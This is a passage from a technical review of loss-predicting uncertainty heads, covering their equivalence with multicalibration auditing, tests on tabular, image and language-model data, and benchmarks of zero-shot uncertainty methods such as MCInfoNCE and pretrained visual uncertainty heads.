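The true risk minus the self-entropy is therefore (p − q) · s(q). For the cat photograph, this is −0.2 × −2.197, or about 0.44 nats, since the true risk is 0.765 and the self-entropy is 0.325.

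### The advantage, and what a head may use

Gollakota and colleagues define the advantage of a head with output u as the reduction in mean squared error from using u instead of self-entropy to predict the actual losses:

adv(u) = E[(ℓ − H(q))²] − E[(ℓ − u)²]

Both terms contain the same random variation in the labels, so it cancels. The advantage of an ideal head, which outputs R, is the average of (p − q)² · s(q)².

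How close a head can get to that depends on what information it receives. They distinguish three levels:

- A prediction-only head receives just q. Self-entropy itself belongs here.
- An input-aware head also receives the input features on which the main model was trained.
- A representation-aware head also receives some representation of the input. An internal representation is one that the main model computes, such as its embedding. An external one comes from elsewhere, for example from another network or a doctor's notes.

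An internal representation contains only information that is already in the input, so a head as powerful as the main model could recompute it. It can still make a large difference to a small head, because the main model has already done the difficult computation. An external representation can contain information that no head could extract from the input.

### Two groups with the same prediction

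Suppose a bank's model gives every loan applicant a 0.9 probability of repaying. The applicants fall into two equally large groups, whose true repayment rates are 0.9 and 0.7. Under squared loss, the self-entropy is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for everyone. This equals the true risk in the first group. In the second, the loss is 0.01 for the 70% who repay and 0.81 for the 30% who don't, so the true risk is 0.25.

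An ideal input-aware head outputs 0.09 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. Its mean squared error is 0.096, compared with 0.1088 for self-entropy. The difference is ½ × 0.16² = 0.0128, a 12% reduction. The remaining error is large because a single applicant's loss is so unpredictable, even for the ideal head.

A prediction-only head cannot distinguish the groups, because q is 0.9 in both. Its best output is the average risk, 0.17, for everyone, which gives an advantage of 0.0064. Half of the ideal head's advantage therefore comes from the model's predictions being too high on average, which the bank could correct by lowering every prediction to 0.8, the average repayment rate.

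| Model's probabilities for the two groups | Self-entropy | True risk | Ideal head's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.09 and 0.25 | 0.0128 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.10 and 0.22 | 0.0036 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0 |

In the second row the model is calibrated, since 80% of the applicants with a prediction of 0.8 repay. A head that can distinguish the groups still has an advantage, which disappears only when the model predicts 0.7 for the second group.

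### Multicalibration

The second row shows that calibration is a weak requirement. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that a predictor can satisfy it by always outputting the overall average. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and co-authors introduced a stricter requirement, multicalibration, in 2018. They wanted predictions to be fair to many overlapping groups of people, so they required the probabilities to be correct on average within every group that a chosen class of tests can pick out.

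A test is a function c that gives each input a weight between −1 and 1. For a simple group, the weight is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. The multicalibration error is the largest weighted average error that any test in the class C can find:

MCE(C, q) = max over c in C of | E[(y − q) · c] |

A test that finds a large error is called a witness. For the bank's calibrated model, the test that picks out the second group gives ½ × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.05, so the multicalibration error is at least 0.05. If every test in C depends only on q, multicalibration reduces to ordinary calibration. Tests can also use the input or a representation of it, as heads can.

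### The equivalence theorem

Gollakota and colleagues prove that a useful head and a witness are nearly the same thing. Take any class F of heads with outputs between 0 and 1, and a proper loss in the same range. Let C contain the test (u − H(q)) · s(q) for every head u in F. Then

½ · max adv(u) over F ≤ MCE(C, q) ≤ √( max adv(u) over F′ )

F′ contains the heads in F and blends of those heads with self-entropy. No head has much of an advantage if and only if no test in C shows much error.

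The proof is short. Write r for the error of self-entropy on one example. By the line formula,

r = ℓ − H(q) = (y − q) · s(q)

so self-entropy's error in predicting the loss is the model's error in predicting the label, multiplied by the slope.

For the first direction, suppose a head has advantage α, and let δ = u − H(q) be its disagreement with self-entropy. Expanding the squares gives

α = E[r²] − E[(r − δ)²] = 2E[δr] − E[δ²] ≤ 2E[δr]

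Therefore E[δ · s(q) · (y − q)] is at least α/2, so the weights δ · s(q) reveal a multicalibration failure of at least that size. In the bank's original model, δ is 0 for the first group and 0.16 for the second, and the slope s(q) is −0.8. The weights are therefore 0 and −0.128, and the weighted error is ½ × (−0.128) × (−0.2) = 0.0128, twice the lower bound of 0.0064.

For the other direction, suppose some function δ between −1 and 1 satisfies E[δ · s(q) · (y − q)] = β, where β is positive. Build a head that moves a small step from self-entropy in the direction of δ, u = H(q) + βδ. Its advantage is

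2β · E[δr] − β² · E[δ²] ≥ 2β² − β² = β²

If u falls outside the range from 0 to 1, clipping it can only reduce the error. For the bank, let δ be 1 in the second group and 0 in the first. Then β is ½ × 0.16 = 0.08, and the head outputs 0.09 for the first group and 0.17 for the second. Its guaranteed advantage is 0.0064, and its actual advantage is 0.0096.

Gollakota and colleagues conclude that finding a useful head is no easier, and not much harder, than auditing the model for multicalibration. This suggests a way to audit a model with only standard regression software, by training a regression to predict the model's losses and testing whether it beats self-entropy on new data. If it does, the places where the two disagree show where the model's probabilities are wrong. If it doesn't, the audit is less informative, because a more powerful regression or one with better features might still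 succeed.

### Errors that a loss cannot reveal

Such an audit can miss a useless model. Under squared loss the slope is 1 − 2q, which is zero at q = 0.5. A model that outputs 0.5 for everyone has a loss of exactly 0.25 whatever the label, even if the true rates are 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in another. Self-entropy therefore predicts the model's loss perfectly, and no head can do better.

The effect is gradual. If the model outputs 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5, self-entropy is off by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If it outputs 0.55 when the true probability is 0.95, the error in the probability is just as large, but self-entropy is off by only 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Since the head's advantage depends on the square of the error in self-entropy, the second mistake contributes 1/64 as much as the first.

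Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with several losses that have different blind spots, which are easy to make. For example, adding a penalty of 0.4 to the squared loss whenever the label is 1 leaves the best prediction unchanged, because the penalty does not depend on q. It changes the slope to 1.4 − 2q, however, and so moves the blind spot to 0.7.

With more than two classes, much more is invisible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives the general form of a proper loss for K classes, which in the notation used here is

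ℓ(y, q) = H(q) + Σₖ (yₖ − qₖ) · sₖ(q)

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and sₖ is the slope of H in the direction of class k. The proof above uses only the two-class version of this identity, so it carries over with a sum in place of the single product. But the loss now depends on just one weighted combination of the errors in all the class probabilities. Say a model gives 0.4 to cat, 0.4 to dog and 0.2 to fox, when the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Its log loss is the same for a cat as for a dog, so its self-entropy of 1.055 nats is exactly right, and a loss-predicting head would find nothing wrong.

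Training a second model to predict the label instead of the loss avoids the problem. *V-ECE* (2026) measures calibration for any number of classes by training a second classifier on the first one's output probabilities. The calibration error is the first classifier's risk minus the second's. If the first outputs 0.5 where the true rate is 0.9, the second learns to output 0.9, and the squared loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Because the second classifier receives only the probabilities, it detects failures of calibration but not of multicalibration. Giving it the embedding as well would be a natural extension.

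### Experiments on bank data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the equivalence on two public data sets of bank customers, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained six kinds of main model: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden layers. For each main model, they trained four loss predictors: a decision tree, the boosted-tree method XGBoost, support vector regression and another three-layer network. Each predictor took the customer's features and the main model's probability as input and learned to predict the main model's squared loss.

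To measure multicalibration, they used features such as occupation, education and gender to define 13 groups of customers in one data set and 15 in the other. For each group they computed the smoothed calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They then took the largest value across the groups.

The advantage of the loss predictors increased with the main model's largest group error for all four kinds of predictor. Within the three poorly calibrated models (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), the advantage was also greater in the groups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and the neural network, it was negligible in every group.

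The experiment tests the theorem only loosely, because it measures the largest error over some fixed groups, while the quantity in the formula depends on the class of heads and gives little weight to errors near 0.5. The results are also scatter plots from only six models on two data sets. The most important finding for practice is that, for three common models trained in the ordinary way to minimise their loss, a second model predicted that loss hardly any better than the models' own probabilities did.

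### Tests on images

Image classifiers leave more room for a head to improve on the model's own probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot adapted the theorem to the zero-one loss, for which the self-entropy is one minus the highest class probability. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and, at every epoch, trained a small head to predict its mistakes on the other 20% from its embeddings. They then measured how the head's advantage on test images changed from the first epoch.

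The head's advantage hardly changed during training on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it rose substantially for the ordinary classifier, both with and without temperature scaling. This fits the theory, since temperature scaling uses a single constant, which can't fix errors that differ between groups of images. The advantage barely rose for an ensemble of five networks or for self-adaptive training, which replaces doubtful labels as training goes on. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes of car, it rose substantially for every method except the ensemble. The plots show changes since the first epoch, so a flat line means that the head's advantage did not grow, but the head may still have had one.

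Rabanser and Papernot also claim that if the best head's advantage is A, a classifier that abstains on some inputs loses at most √(2A) in accuracy, at any coverage, by choosing the wrong inputs to answer. This can fail at low coverage. Suppose a classifier is completely confident on 1% of inputs and always wrong on them. On the rest, its confidence is 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time. An ideal head has an advantage of 0.01, so their limit is 0.14. But at 1% coverage the classifier answers exactly the inputs it gets wrong, so its accuracy is 0 when it could be 0.9. Their proof omits a factor of 1/coverage. A limit of √(2A/coverage) holds for an ideal head, so a small advantage is reassuring at 80% coverage but much less informative at 1%.

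### Tests on language models

A head that reads only the embedding can also do worse than self-entropy. *ALIEN* (Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 uncertainty scores on seven data sets, for five language models fine-tuned to classify text. One was a linear probe, a single layer that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is wrong. Using the last layer's activations, the probe had an average rank of 6.0, worse than the 3.2 for the model's own entropy, which needs no extra training.

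With two classes, a classifier is least certain when the embedding lies near the boundary between them, and more certain the further away it lies on either side. A linear probe struggles to capture this because its score can only rise steadily from one side to the other and so can't be highest in the middle. Zabolotnyi and colleagues suggest another cause, that the data sets are too small to train such methods without overfitting.

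Their own head, ALIEN, is a copy of the classifier's final layer. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the copy's probabilities, divided by ln K so that it lies between 0 and 1. Before training, this score ranks inputs exactly as the original entropy does. They then train the copy to predict the classifier's mistakes, with penalties for moving the scores away from the original entropy and the weights away from their starting values. ALIEN had the best AUROC in 32 of the 35 combinations of model and data set. The table shows two of them, both for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5.

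| Data set | Linear probe, last layer | Model's entropy | ALIEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (20 topics) | 0.713 | 0.851 | 0.878 |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 0.833 | 0.821 | 0.891 |

The embeddings therefore did contain information about mistakes that the probabilities didn't reflect. A head that is given the self-entropy only needs to learn a correction to it, which seems to take much less data.

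Other recent comparisons found little or no gain. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) used probes to predict whether programs written by language models were correct. For DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, against 0.838 for the entropy of the model's output, on only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe's AUROC was 0.677, lower than the 0.703 for the log-probability of the output.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which families of physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, which is a related target but not a loss. Its probe beat an entropy baseline of 0.727 by 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The baseline was a predictor fitted to the entropy, rather than the raw entropy itself, and the paper recommends this comparison as the default. The bank example shows why, since a predictor that received only q could achieve half of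 the head's advantage there. Comparing the head with raw self-entropy therefore counts gains available from simple recalibration as part of the head's advantage.

Even a real gain may come from detecting how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used activations from early in a model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be right. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the activations added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

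### A dilemma for networks with two heads

The theorem is awkward for anyone who trains a loss-predicting head on a classifier's own embedding. Gollakota and colleagues point out that when training ends, either the head has little advantage over self-entropy, or the classifier's probabilities are worse than they could be and the head shows where. The head is unnecessary in the first case, and in the second the engineers should fix the classifier.

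For two classes, the fix requires almost no extra work. Solving the risk formula for the true probability gives

p = q + (u − H(q)) / s(q)

For the bank's second group, this is 0.9 + 0.16/(−0.8) = 0.7. A good head can therefore already be used to compute better probabilities than the model's own, except near the blind spot, where the slope is close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error in u.

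A repaired classifier is also more versatile than a head, which predicts only the loss it was trained on. The classifier's self-entropy is available for any loss without further training. Gollakota and colleagues give an algorithm for building a single model whose self-entropy is nearly as good as the best head in a class, for every proper loss in a very broad family. No head in the class can beat it by more than 16α + 4ε, where α is the strength of the weakest pattern the training procedure can reliably detect and ε is a precision the designer chooses. This guarantee is loose. With α and ε both set to 0.001, the limit is 0.02, which is more than the head's whole advantage in the bank example.

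Gollakota and colleagues themselves offer one reply to the dilemma, which is that a head may be useful during training even if it is redundant by the end. They compare it to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The second network helps the first improve, and ideally can no longer tell the difference by the end of training. A loss-predicting head could similarly expose regions where the classifier is miscalibrated, but this helps the classifier only if its training responds to what the head finds, which a stop-gradient rules out.

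### When the head has other information

The head may have information that the main model never had. Suppose a company trains a network to screen X-rays from many hospitals. A hospital that uses it also has the patients' histories and its doctors' observations. The network can be perfectly multicalibrated for everything visible in an X-ray and still be too confident about patients with a certain history. A head that receives the history can learn to detect this overconfidence. A corrected classifier could learn it too, but the hospital may not have the means to retrain the network.

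Outside information does not always help much. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (Shen, 2026) studied a network that predicts the functions of proteins from a map of which proteins interact. The network passes information along the map's connections, so it might do worse on remote proteins. The paper tested whether a protein's remoteness helped explain the network's loss after accounting for the entropy of its predictions and several simpler properties of the protein. Remoteness did help in 19 of 24 tissues, but it explained only 0.37% of the remaining variation. Using remoteness to decide which predictions to trust made almost no difference.

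### When there is nothing to repair, or no way to repair it

Regression models have no self-entropy to compete with, and models for image segmentation, which marks the outline of an object, may have none either.

A classifier that outputs only a class name is an intermediate case. Gollakota and colleagues show that the theory still applies to two-class problems if no relabelling, such as answering "dog" whenever the classifier now answers "cat", would improve the answers. The fraction of times each answer is correct then serves as the missing probability. If 95% of the classifier's "cat" answers are right, its self-entropy under zero-one loss is 0.05 for all of them. A head that can tell easy cats from hard ones can predict the loss better than this constant does.

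Repairing the main model may be impractical, for example if it belongs to someone else or a regulator has approved it in its current form. The data may also have changed since training. A model that is multicalibrated for one population may not be multicalibrated for another, and a head trained on recent labelled examples can learn where the model's probabilities are no longer accurate.

Converting a predicted loss into a corrected probability works for two classes because a single number determines both probabilities. With K classes, K − 1 probabilities need correcting, and the predicted loss supplies only one equation. The pretrained image heads of Kirchhof and colleagues, for example, are an alternative to the entropy of about 21,000 class probabilities. Learning one number for each image is a much smaller task than correcting all of those probabilities.

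## Transfer to unseen image datasets against variational and contrastive methods

A classifier's probabilities are hard to use on images whose classes it has never seen. A network trained on ImageNet cannot name most of the species in a set of bird photographs, but its embeddings may still place two pictures of the same species close together. People often use pretrained networks to search for similar pictures or as a starting point for training on a small data set. They want an uncertainty score for each embedding without needing labels for the new images, a setting researchers call zero-shot transfer.

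Loss-predicting heads are one source of uncertainty scores. Most competing methods measure either the disagreement between several predictions or the spread of an embedding.

### Disagreement between predictions

Monte Carlo dropout collects predictions by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The chest X-ray study described earlier, *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, runs each image through the network 30 times with a dropout rate of 10%. Its score for each finding is the standard deviation of the 30 probabilities. The final prediction comes from a separate pass with dropout off.

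An ensemble replaces the random passes with several networks trained from different random starting points. Both methods offer two scores, the entropy of the average prediction and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose one network gives a photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and a second gives it 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Two networks that both give 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average and entropy, although their predictions are identical. The divergence separates the two cases, since it is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats for the first pair and zero for the second.

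SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) achieves a similar effect with one forward pass. It replaces the classifier's final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows for embeddings far from the training data. A larger variance brings the class probabilities closer together, and the entropy of these probabilities is the uncertainty score.

### The spread of an embedding

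A probabilistic embedding represents an image as a distribution over the embedding space instead of a single point. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance for each dimension. The distribution should be wider for a blurry picture than for a clear one.

No data set contains the correct widths for images' distributions, so training has to reward them indirectly. Hedged instance embeddings (HIB), which Seong Joon Oh and co-authors introduced in 2019, do this by comparing pairs of images. The method draws random points from both images' distributions, converts the similarity of each pair of points into a probability that the images match, and averages the results. For example, a blurry animal might be equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the method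 compares it with a clear cat. If the network places the blurry picture on top of the cat, with a match probability of 0.95, the log loss is 0.05 when the animal is a cat and 3.00 when it is a dog, or 1.52 on average. If it spreads the distribution until the match probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69 either way, so training favors the wider distribution.

The original method is also variational. It penalizes distributions that differ from a fixed, broad one, which keeps their widths from shrinking to zero.

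Three other methods compare images with classes or class probabilities:

- ELK (expected likelihood kernel) gives every class a distribution of its own and trains each image's distribution to overlap with that of the right class. A formula gives the overlap exactly, so no sampling is necessary.
- nivMF (non-isotropic von Mises-Fisher) lets the class distributions have different widths in different directions. That rules out the formula, so the method estimates the overlap from random draws.
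- HET-XL predicts a full covariance matrix for each embedding, draws samples, and averages the class probabilities they lead to. Its score is either the determinant of the matrix or the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

### How MCInfoNCE works

Contrastive training needs no class labels. With InfoNCE, the usual loss, the network learns to place two random crops of the same photograph close together and far from crops of other photographs. InfoNCE produces no uncertainty score, so researchers sometimes use the length of the embedding as a rough substitute, treating shorter embeddings as less certain.

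Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, turned InfoNCE into a method with a score, Monte-Carlo InfoNCE or MCInfoNCE. It places embeddings on the surface of a sphere and gives each image a von Mises-Fisher distribution there, a bell-shaped patch with density proportional to exp(κ μ·z) at the point z. The direction μ is the centre of the patch, and the concentration κ is large when the patch is small. With crops as the training pairs, one step runs as follows:

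1. Crop every photograph in the batch twice. Two crops of one photograph are positives for each other, and crops of other photographs are negatives.
2. Compute the embedding of each crop and scale it to unit length, which gives μ. A small head on the embedding outputs κ.
3. Draw K random points from each crop's distribution, in a way that lets gradients reach both μ and κ.
4. For each draw k, compute the probability of picking the right partner z⁺ out of a line-up that also contains the negatives zₘ⁻:

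   pₖ = exp(t z·z⁺) / (exp(t z·z⁺) + Σₘ exp(t z·zₘ⁻))

The constant t sets how close two points must be to count as a match. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average of the K probabilities, −ln((1/K) Σ pₖ). Training updates the network and the head to lower this loss.

After training, the score is 1/κ(x).

The order of operations in step 5 rewards widths that reflect the actual uncertainty. Suppose a crop shows so little that its partner is equally likely to lie in region A or region B of the sphere. Let p be 0.9 when a draw lands in the partner's region and 0.01 when it doesn't. If all the draws land in A, the loss is 0.105 half the time and 4.605 the other half, which averages 2.36. If half the draws land in each region, the average probability is 0.455 wherever the partner is, and the loss is 0.79.

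Kirchhof and colleagues also proved that an encoder can learn the exact widths. They assume that a hidden vector on the sphere generates each image, that these vectors are evenly spread, and that the vectors which could have produced a given image follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution. With unlimited negatives and the correct t, the encoder with the lowest loss recovers the centre and width of every such distribution, up to a rotation of the sphere. The proof shows that the loss is lowest when every pair of images gets its true probability of matching. That probability depends only on the two widths and the angle between the two centres, and it can be correct for all pairs only if every width and angle is correct.

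They checked the result on artificial data with known widths. The rank correlation between the predicted and true concentrations was 0.82 for MCInfoNCE, 0.92 for ELK, which has no such proof, and −0.02 for their version of hedged instance embeddings. MCInfoNCE's predictions were closer to the true values than ELK's.

### Scoring an embedding on new classes

Researchers usually test embeddings on unseen classes by looking at nearest neighbours. They embed every test image and check whether the closest other image has the same class. Recall@1 is the share of images for which it does. The test uses labels only for scoring, so the network does not need to have been trained on those classes.

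In their 2023 benchmark, Kirchhof and colleagues extended this to uncertainty scores with the R-AUROC, which measures how well a score picks out the images whose nearest neighbour has the wrong class.

A classifier trained on the embeddings can get an image right even when the image's nearest neighbour is wrong, so they go too far in arguing that a misplaced embedding will lead to errors in every later task. The misplaced embedding can also be the neighbour's, which a score computed from the first image alone cannot detect. Every method is therefore likely to fall well short of 1.

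R-AUROC is also computed from each network's own mistakes, so networks with different embeddings are evaluated on slightly different tasks. The benchmark therefore reports Recall@1 alongside it. A loss-predicting head has a further difficulty because it was trained to predict the log loss on ImageNet classes but is tested on nearest neighbours among other classes.

### The 2023 benchmark

The benchmark compared eleven methods: loss prediction, the eight just described that produce their own scores, InfoNCE scored by embedding length, and an ordinary classifier scored by the entropy of its class probabilities. Kirchhof and colleagues trained each method on ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, with two main models, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-Medium. Both models started from weights already trained on ImageNet and were trained for another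 32 epochs. The researchers tried ten settings for each method and network, then ran the best one with three random seeds.

The tests used half the classes in each of CUB-200-2011 (bird species), CARS196 (car models) and Stanford Online Products (items photographed for eBay). The whole project took 3.2 years of GPU time.

MCInfoNCE had the highest average R-AUROC, 0.569, followed by loss prediction at 0.568. For comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labelled examples of the test classes and scored by entropy reached 0.68. The two best transferred methods therefore achieved a little over a third of this reference model's improvement over guessing (0.5).

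Loss prediction was also second in average Recall@1, with 0.53 against 0.57 for nivMF. Kirchhof and colleagues called loss prediction the best method overall because it was near the top on both measures. Embeddings generally transferred much better than uncertainty scores. With settings chosen for Recall@1, the best transferred ResNet-50 reached 0.48, not far below the 0.54 of a network trained on the test classes.

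The methods ranked very differently on the two networks, which the averages don't show. ELK was among the three methods with the best R-AUROC on both, but the other two were MCInfoNCE and nivMF on ResNet-50, and loss prediction and SNGP on ViT-Medium. In a later thesis, Kirchhof explains that on ViT-Medium the gradients for MCInfoNCE's embeddings were orders of magnitude stronger than those for its uncertainty scores, so the two tasks did not train well together. This is another case of the conflict over shared layers, even though MCInfoNCE has a single loss.

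Ensembles and plain class entropy did badly. Dropout was the slowest method because it needs ten passes per image. It took 13.1 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 3.7 for both the ordinary classifier and the one with a loss-predicting head. These times include loading the data, so the difference in computation alone is larger. The head added 4.2 million weights to a network of 25.6 million.

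### How much the ranking means

MCInfoNCE leads the second-place method by 0.001 with three seeds each, which is no evidence that it is better. In the earlier table of design changes, five runs of one unchanged loss-predicting head differed from their median by up to 0.004. The results support identifying a group of good methods, but not ranking the methods within it.

The choice of settings is a bigger problem. Kirchhof and colleagues chose each method's settings by its R-AUROC on labelled validation images from the same three collections, though of other classes. Someone with an unlabelled collection can't do this. Performance on ImageNet is a poor substitute, because its rank correlation with R-AUROC on the new collections was just 0.09 across all the trained models. A better guide was how often a model gives a cropped image a higher score than the original, which had a rank correlation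 of 0.54. But a model can get nearly everything right on that test, as ELK did on ViT-Medium with 99%, and the test is then little help in choosing settings. The published figures are probably somewhat better than a user without labels would get.

The benchmark also tested several competing methods in altered form. The ensemble had ten final layers on one shared network, which saved computation but gave all ten the same embedding. If the network places a sparrow among the finches, every layer works from that mistake. The benchmark did not test a proper ensemble, which trains separate networks. Hedged instance embeddings were tested without their variational penalty, and their loss for mismatched pairs was changed to stabilise training, so their weak result is little evidence about the original method. SNGP has many settings, and Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that ten trials may have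 missed good combinations.

The formula for MCInfoNCE printed in the benchmark paper also differs from the original method. It computes a loss for each of 16 draws and averages the losses, whereas the original averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. With the printed formula, splitting the draws in the example with regions A and B would give an average loss of 2.36, no better than placing them all in A. In general, an average of losses over several points can't be lower than the loss at the best single point, so training would not favor wide distributions for ambiguous images. If the code follows the printed formula, the proof does not apply, and MCInfoNCE's good result has some other cause.

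The practical value of zero-shot scores depends on how much work labelling takes. Kirchhof and colleagues found that ordinary classifier training on about two labelled images per class was enough to match the R-AUROC of the best transferred methods. That means 200 labels for the birds and 196 for the cars, which someone who knows the subject could produce in an afternoon, but 22,636 for the products.

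### Pretrained heads in 2024

For *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof and a partly different team chose to scale up loss prediction rather than probabilistic embeddings, mainly for convenience. Kirchhof writes that loss prediction adapts to any loss by construction, while MCInfoNCE needs random draws during training, which might put users off. The team also reports that loss prediction scaled better in initial experiments, but published no figures for that comparison.

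They moved to ViT-Base, since nobody had released a ViT-Medium trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and changed the method in two stages. The first introduced the stop-gradient and the ranking objective on a frozen network. The second replaced ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-21k. Kirchhof and colleagues report these gains on the same three test collections, with the distance from the median to the furthest run:

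| Change | R-AUROC | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient, frozen network and ranking objective | +0.021 ± 0.030 | +0.065 ± 0.012 |
| ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k | +0.028 ± 0.014 | Not comparable, because the network's own weights differ |

The clearest gain is in Recall@1. Freezing the network only prevents the head from damaging the embeddings, so this gain shows how much damage the head had been doing. The first gain in R-AUROC is smaller than its spread and could be chance. The second is twice its spread, so the larger data set probably helped.

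The final ViT-Base head had an average R-AUROC of 0.608 on the three collections, and heads on vision transformers of other sizes also beat the 2023 results. This was the best published performance on the benchmark at the time. However, the comparison doesn't show whether loss prediction is better than MCInfoNCE, because it uses the other methods' 2023 scores, which were obtained with less training data and without a stop-gradient. MCInfoNCE in particular might have improved with a fix for conflicting gradients, since these limited its performance on ViT-Medium.

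### Twelve collections and a simpler rival

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested the ViT-Base head on nine more datasets. They also computed the entropy of the original classifier's probabilities over its roughly 21,000 classes, which requires no such head. The table gives the R-AUROC of both.

| Collection | Loss-predicting head | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
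| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.691 | 0.697 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Describable Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Stanford Online Products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| CARS196 | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Treeversity (plants) | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.495 | 0.524 |

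The head does better than guessing on eleven of the twelve datasets, though only barely on some. The exception is the house-number dataset. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that telling digits apart is too specialised a task for a score trained on general photographs. That seems right, because a sharp, well-lit picture of a house is easy for a classifier of everyday objects even if the number on it is hard to read.

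The second column contains the more important finding, which the paper puts in an appendix. The head is better on seven collections and the entropy on five, and their averages over all twelve are 0.652 and 0.648. The order of the collections from easiest to hardest is also almost the same for both scores, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

There is little sign that the head learned anything about transfer beyond what the classifier's own probabilities already contained. Gollakota and colleagues' theorem would suggest a small advantage of this kind for a well-calibrated classifier, but it concerns the size of losses on familiar data, not rankings on new data.

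Class entropy was one of the methods that failed in the 2023 benchmark, where the classifiers were trained on 1,000 classes. With 21,000 classes, it averages 0.584 on the birds, cars and products, above the 0.569 of the benchmark's best method. The networks also differ, so the added classes may not account for all of the improvement. But a classifier trained to distinguish thousands of similar things is probably uncertain about more of the hard images in a new dataset. The breadth of the training data seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

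Kirchhof and colleagues call the entropy impractical because it requires the classifier's final layer, which is far larger than the loss-prediction head, grows with the number of classes, and is missing from networks trained for other purposes. These are good reasons to prefer the small head in a finished product. They matter less to someone who has already downloaded the whole classifier, and training the head requires the classifier's losses anyway.

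### Safer image search

Kirchhof and colleagues also tested the head in a search for similar images. For each picture in Oxford Pets, the system returned the nearest other picture, which was the wrong breed 22.8% of the time. They first dropped the 10% of queries with the highest uncertainty scores, then also removed the most uncertain 10% of the pictures the search could return.

| | Oxford Pets, wrong results | ImageNet-1k, wrong results |
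|---|---|---|
| All images | 22.8% | 38.2% |
| Without uncertain queries | 19.6% | 34.3% |
| Also without uncertain results | 16.3% | 30.7% |

The second improvement is about as large as the first, so many errors come from the neighbour rather than the picture being searched for.

Rejecting a tenth of the searches lowered the error rate from 22.8% to 19.6%. A perfect uncertainty score would have rejected only searches that fail, lowering the rate to about 14%. The figures imply that around 52% of the rejected searches would have failed, more than twice the usual rate, and that the other 48% would have worked. Whether rejecting them all is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong result is.

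The paper describes the procedure as fully unsupervised, but the procedure selected the most uncertain 10% of images within each class, which requires labels. Without labels, a user would have to set one threshold for the whole collection. Difficult breeds would then lose more images than easy ones, and some might become hard to find.

### Satellite and aerial images

The most direct follow-up uses the 2024 code and weights on overhead images of the Earth. Kondylatos and colleagues trained heads on two such datasets, BigEarthNet (satellite images of Europe at 10 metres per pixel) and Flair (aerial images of France at 20 centimetres per pixel), and compared these heads with the published ones trained on ImageNet.

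These images usually contain several classes, such as forest, water and farmland, so it isn't obvious when two images count as "the same class". The researchers defined several versions of the nearest-neighbour test. A strict version requires the neighbour to contain every class in the image, while a lenient one requires a single class in common. Others compare how much of each image every class covers. The researchers scored uncertainty against these graded results with the coefficient of predictive ability, which equals the AUROC when there are two outcomes and is also 0.5 for guessing.

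The heads trained on ImageNet failed, and did worse than guessing on most measures. Heads trained on overhead images did better, including on places and subjects they had not seen. The heads trained on Flair gave the best results on forests in Chile and New Zealand. Heads trained on land images also worked on floating debris at sea.

The ImageNet networks' embeddings were about as good at finding similar images as those of the specialised networks. Kondylatos and colleagues attribute the problem to the heads alone. That is plausible, but the comparison changed both the head and the network. An embedding can keep enough information to match forest images with each other and still lose the details that make one harder than another. Training a head to predict losses on satellite images from ImageNet embeddings would distinguish the two explanations.

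The scores are modest even within one data set. For heads trained and tested on BigEarthNet, the coefficient on the strict test was 0.657 for the smallest vision transformer and 0.607 for the largest. The largest had better embeddings, with 72% of neighbours passing the test compared with 53% for the smallest, but its remaining errors were harder to predict.

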